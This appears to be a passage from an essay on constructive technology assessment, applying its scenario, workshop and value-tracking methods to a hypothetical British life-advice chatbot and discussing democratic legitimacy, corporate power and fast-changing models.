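Next, the assessors start from the pattern they have found and write scenarios of how the technology and society might change together. Te Kulve wrote three about how the waiting might end. In one, university and industry researchers collaborate, but their work leads only to minor uses. In another, the prospect of strict regulation drives small companies away, while large ones welcome the certainty. In the last, a consortium brings in consumer organisations and risk researchers early and wins wider support. The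 scenarios include setbacks that developers would not have predicted.

Workshops then bring together people who seldom meet, and the scenarios give them something specific to argue about. Developers tend to see the rest of society as obstacles to their project, whereas regulators and consumer groups compare the project with alternatives. In a workshop, each side can question the other's assumptions without having to commit to anything. Researchers in a Dutch nanotechnology programme ran almost twenty such workshops, and the less successful ones were those where participants had little at stake.

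Finally, participants take what they have learned back to their own organisations, and developers revise the design. Nothing obliges them to.

Schot proposes three criteria for judging the process: whether participants anticipate social effects early and repeatedly, whether they treat technical and social choices as connected, and whether they learn. He distinguishes first-order learning, which means getting better at meeting existing demands, from second-order learning, which means questioning those demands. A chatbot company would be doing first-order learning if it discovered that users wanted shorter replies, and second-order learning if it began to ask why its chatbot treats every personal problem as something to solve with a plan.

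Ordinary consumer research rarely gets that far. Schot describes carmakers who invite drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration. Because the questionnaire asks about these qualities, the results suggest that drivers want more of them.

### Making values the subject

A chatbot's effect on ideas of the good life is what Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder call a soft impact. Lindeman explains in *Experiencing socio-technical futures* (2018) that soft impacts are hard to quantify, that their causes are unclear and that people have not settled whether they are good or bad. Two extensions of CTA are meant to anticipate them.

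Marianne Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed a method for writing scenarios in which moral views change along with the technology. Scenario writers describe current moral beliefs and practices, work out what arguments a new technology would provoke, and judge how people might plausibly resolve them. That resolution becomes the background for the next round of change. The resulting short stories, called technomoral vignettes, show readers a future from the point of view of people who find it normal.

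In a vignette set in 2034, for example, a man might tell his friends that he has moved home to look after his mother. They are kind about it, but one asks what his adviser said, and another asks what his plan is for afterwards. He has no plan and feels embarrassed. A safety test would not detect any harm to anyone in this story.

Asle Kiran, Nelly Oudshoorn and Peter-Paul Verbeek proposed ethical CTA as an alternative to checklists of ethical questions. Checklists rest on the assumption that their standards will stay the same while the technology changes. Someone assessing a chatbot might ask whether it respects users' independence, but after ten years of using chatbots, people might see deciding without one as reckless rather than independent. In ethical CTA, assessors therefore ask how a technology could change the standards by which people will judge it, and they keep asking as the design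 develops.

Predicting that people will adopt a new standard does not show that the standard is right. If everyone in 2034 approves of the friends' questions, that might be moral progress, or they might have forgotten something their parents knew. So a workshop could ask participants to judge the vignette twice, by their own standards and by those of its characters, and explain any difference.

### What one project changed

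The Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, used CTA in a project on protein foods that could replace meat. Representatives of universities, supermarkets, food companies, consumers, environmental groups and government ministries met three times. They described how they imagined people using the foods and negotiated minimum standards for them. Schot reports that the process helped redirect research, because developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture. Several companies and universities then started new research programmes.

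This was a real change to a technology at an early stage, but the account comes from Schot, who helped to found CTA, and it does not follow the foods into shops. He acknowledges that the participants never discussed food values, such as what meat means to people, and treated the way people eat as fixed. They learned how to make a better substitute without questioning what they wanted from a meal. Schot also notes that the whole process aimed at consensus, and that the companies did not continue with CTA in their later research.

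Conflict produced deeper learning in his other main example, the expansion of Rotterdam's harbour. The government opened the planning to the public in 1996, and environmental groups disputed whether the harbour needed more land at all. The argument made participants re-examine their assumptions about growth. Yet 71% of those surveyed said citizens had little influence on the outcome, and the government decided to build.

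A chatbot project modelled on the one for protein foods might produce clearer and friendlier advice without anyone asking what the advice was for. To avoid this, the organisers would have to put disagreements about the good life on the agenda and not insist on resolving them.

### Assessments of generative AI so far

*Generative KI für TA* (Eppler and Heil, 2025) points out that technology assessors both study generative AI and use it in their own work. Parliamentary offices have published a good deal about using it. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) considers its uses in advising parliaments. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, reports in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* that it has tested a local language model for finding trends in large amounts of text, as well as chatbots for research and science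 communication. These projects may improve advice to politicians, but they don't involve the public in designing chatbots.

Other work has assessed the technology itself. The University of Michigan's STPP, a science and technology policy programme, studied language models by analogy with earlier technologies to inform how the models are developed and regulated. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) asked lay people who should address generative AI's harms to the media and how, then used language models to condense the answers for policymakers. This is a form of participatory assessment, but it informs policy rather than design.

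*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to CTA. Its researchers worked with three communities on criteria for judging such images, which a developer could use to decide what to improve. They found the scoring difficult to automate, and they discuss a tension between involving people closely and evaluating at scale. Criteria for advice would probably be harder still, because people in one community who agree on what a wedding dress looks like may still disagree about whether to marry.

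None of these projects applied the whole procedure, from mapping to redesign, to a chatbot's advice about how to live. An invented case can show what that would involve.

### A hypothetical life-advice chatbot

Suppose a British company plans to sell a chatbot that advises people on work, family and relationships. It rents a general model from an American firm and adds its own instructions, training examples and memory. Eight months before release, it pays an independent team to run a constructive technology assessment (CTA). Everything that follows, including the figures, is hypothetical.

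In six weeks of interviews, the assessors learn that the product team measures success by how many suggested tasks users tick off, mainly because ticks are easy to count. Several employers want to buy the chatbot for their staff. The company's managers want to know how users are doing a year later, but fear that a rival will release first if they wait to find out. As in food packaging, all the parties would prefer a different arrangement but don't want to be the first to change.

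*Reality Check* (2025) describes a process from the Alan Turing Institute that begins by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. The assessors do the same and invite 24 people:

- Eight work on the technology, including the writers of the training examples, the head of sales and an engineer from the American firm.
- Ten live with the consequences of such advice. The accountant, the founder and the daughter are there as users. The accountant's partner and the man whose sister moved abroad are there because other people's conversations could change their lives.
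- Six bring other knowledge: a counsellor, the superior of a convent, an employer, a carers' charity worker, a regulator and a psychologist who studies values.

Before the first workshop, everyone reads two scenarios.

In this scenario, the company trains each new version of the chatbot on completed tasks. The chatbot becomes very good at turning worries into steps, and users love it. Employers offer it to staff, and managers start asking about people's plans in appraisals. Applying for jobs produces more completed tasks than sitting with a sick father, so the chatbot suggests it more often. After five years, a regulator investigates, finds that users are highly satisfied and closes the case, although users now define a good year as one in which they completed their plan.

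In one scenario, a newspaper reports that a chatbot encouraged a man to move abroad without mentioning his frail mother. The company then makes the chatbot ask every user about relatives who might need them. Charities praise the change, and councils recommend the chatbot to families. Councils then notice that more relatives are providing care and cut the budget for paid respite. Women answer the question at greater length than men, so they get more advice about caring. A rival company advertises a chatbot that "won't make you feel guilty", and families argue about which one to believe.

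The second scenario matters because many participants arrive wanting exactly that reminder. It makes them consider what would happen if they got their way. The workshop then turns to four design choices:

| Choice | One option | Another option | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Give advice at once | Ask what matters to the user | Easy, by changing an instruction |
| Attention | Leave it to the model | Properly consider everyone the user calls important | Moderate, with new examples and tests |
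| Memory | Store the user's priorities | Ask afresh each time | Hard once users rely on it |
| Training signal | Completed tasks | Users' verdicts months later | Hardest, since it shapes every later version |

The head of sales says that people will leave if the chatbot questions them before helping. The counsellor says that some of her clients leave for the same reason, but that she still questions them. The accountant's partner then points out something the engineers hadn't considered, which is that if the chatbot stores what the accountant wanted in January, when she was angry with him, it may still treat that as her goal in June.

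At a second workshop a month later, the company presents a revised design. The chatbot follows the attention rule and begins by asking one question, which users can switch off. Every few months, it shows users their stored priorities and asks whether they still hold. The company agrees not to train on completed tasks for the first year, because training on them would be the hardest choice to undo. The participants still disagree about whether the chatbot should ever mention relatives whom the user has not brought up, and the assessors record both sides' reasons.

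### What to track after release

The participants also agree on what to measure and what would count as a warning. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends identifying the people affected and their goals, choosing indicators, working out how the system might change people's behaviour, and then measuring results over time and in different groups. It defines a system's usefulness by how much it improves people's ability to achieve their goals. That definition, like a measure of regret, can miss a change in the goals.

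The hypothetical company therefore tracks four things:

- **Attention in replies.** At every update, it sends the chatbot 200 test messages in matched pairs, and compares how much space each person and goal gets.
- **Users' priorities.** Volunteers fill in a values questionnaire at the start and after three and twelve months. The company randomly gives half of them a version without the new attention rule.
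- **Effects on other people.** Partners and relatives who consent report on how much time they spend with the user and who provides care.
- **Standards.** Each year, researchers show vignettes such as the one about the man and his mother to people in towns where the chatbot arrived early and towns where it arrived late. They ask what people think of him.

The questionnaire needs many volunteers if lasting effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

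*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. A difference of 0.4, close to the temporary shifts that Rahman and colleagues observed, requires about 98 people per group. A lasting difference a quarter of that size requires about 1,570, plus extra to allow for people who drop out. A company with a few hundred volunteers that found no effect could not conclude that there was none.

The comparison of towns is the least precise measure, because towns differ in many ways, but it is the only one of the four that could detect a change in people who never use the chatbot. The participants also agree on how the company should respond to a warning. If the attention tests show that replies have started to neglect people whom users call important, the company restores the previous version within a week. If priorities or standards change, it publishes the result and reconvenes the workshop, since people might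 welcome the change on reflection.

### Who gets a say

Nobody elected the 24 participants, who helped to design something that might influence a million people. Genus (2006), in *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse*, argues that CTA would benefit from being explicitly based on democratic principles, and notes practical limits on what non-experts can do. Genus and Coles (2005), in *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment*, point out that some participants can argue better than others. The accountant's partner, who sells things for a living, might argue as well as the head of sales, but a carer who has not slept properly for a week might be unable to.

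Supporters of CTA disagree about whether this criticism is fair. Schot says its proponents never made democracy a prominent goal, though he expects CTA to make design more democratic. Others do make democracy the goal. ZSI, an Austrian research institute, begins its page *Constructive Technology Assessment* by saying that CTA aims to democratise innovation. Genus and Stirling find that in practice CTA has focused mainly on scientists, funders, policymakers and companies, so that citizens can seem secondary.

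The modest aim is defensible for food packaging, where a workshop succeeds if it produces a safer wrapper, but it is less adequate when the design could change people's ideas of a good life. The workshop can still discover problems and invent options, as it did with memory, but it has no authority to decide a disputed default for everyone. The company could pass the question about unmentioned relatives to a citizens' assembly, along with the scenarios and both sides' reasons. The assembly would then start with better options than it could have produced in a weekend.

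### What makes the result better

CTA is meant to produce better technology, but the participants decide what "better" means during the process. This would be a problem even if they were perfectly representative. If all 24 had liked the reminder, that would not have shown it was fair to the women who got more advice about caring.

In 1999, Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's assessment office, argued that technology assessment without explicit ethics has a "normative deficit": it is presented as neutral advice, with no justification of its standards, so participants end up asking what is politically feasible instead of what is right (recounted in Grunwald and Frigo, 2026, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*). He thought the ethics of technology, by contrast, often lacked evidence and had little to offer policymakers.

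Both fields have changed since then, and ethical CTA is partly an attempt to combine them. But even ethical CTA mainly helps people see how standards might change. Someone still has to argue for one standard over another. In the hypothetical case, the assessors could require a written reason for every design choice and test it with Habermas's distinction between moral and ethical questions. The attention rule would pass, as it did for the citizens' assembly. Training on completed tasks would have trouble passing, since the only reasons for it were that ticks are easy to count and good for sales.

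Grunwald wants assessors to act as honest brokers, who lay out alternatives with the arguments for and against each and leave the decision to others. This approach suits questions about the good life well, but it assumes that the people who decide will listen to arguments.

### Powerful companies

The company in the example paid for the assessment, chose when it happened and could have ignored it. Genus and Stirling warn that exercises in responsible innovation often focus on how to carry out established companies' plans, not on which plan to follow. The 24 participants discussed how a life-advice chatbot should behave, but nobody asked them whether the money would do more good if spent on counsellors.

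The Dutch programme had similar trouble. Schot reports that users and citizens did not take part in most of its projects, partly because managers felt they could secure funding only by offering promising technology to businesses. In Rotterdam, many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and commented only afterwards, which can weaken the process when the participants are powerful.

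Delvenne and Parotte, in *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, trace part of the problem to assessors' reliance on Habermas's ideal of rational agreement. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that some conflicts of value have no rational solution and that a show of consensus hides who has the power. They would keep deliberation but want assessors to make room for lasting opposition. For the chatbot, that could mean publishing a minority report, or letting the carers' charity withdraw and say why.

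Independent funding would also help. The Rathenau Institute's predecessor once recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its funds on assessing impacts from the start. A government that subsidises AI could attach the same condition and have someone other than the subsidised company choose the assessors, so that the company could no longer decide whether anyone examined its chatbot.

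### Models that change every few months

The hypothetical assessment took about five months from the first interview to the last workshop. The American firm could easily have replaced the underlying model in that time, and the new one might favor different values. Workshop participants cannot examine every version in detail.

Some parts of a chatbot change more slowly than the model. The rule about attention, the policy on memory and the choice of training signal can all outlast several models. The 200 test messages can too, and running them on a new version takes only hours. The company could therefore repeat the tests at every update and hold workshops once a year, or sooner if a measure indicates a possible problem. Scoring is the weak point, because if another language model judges how seriously a reply takes the user's partner, it may share the leaning it is supposed to detect. People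 would therefore have to check a sample by hand.

Distance is harder to deal with than speed. The British company can write instructions and examples, but it can't change the American firm's pretraining, and the firm's engineer might not come to the next workshop. A user in Leeds can also use a general chatbot, which no British participant helped design, instead of the assessed one.

Governments could use what Schot calls technology forcing, where regulators set a demanding requirement and leave developers to work out how to meet it. He counts this as a form of CTA because it can make developers, regulators and the public respond to one another without meeting. A regulator could require any widely used chatbot that gives personal advice to pass published tests of how it divides attention, wherever its maker is based. Large buyers such as the National Health Service could put the same condition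 in their contracts. Both measures would work better if several countries acted together, since a firm might withdraw from a small market. Someone would also have to write the tests, and could start by holding a workshop that includes the accountant's partner.
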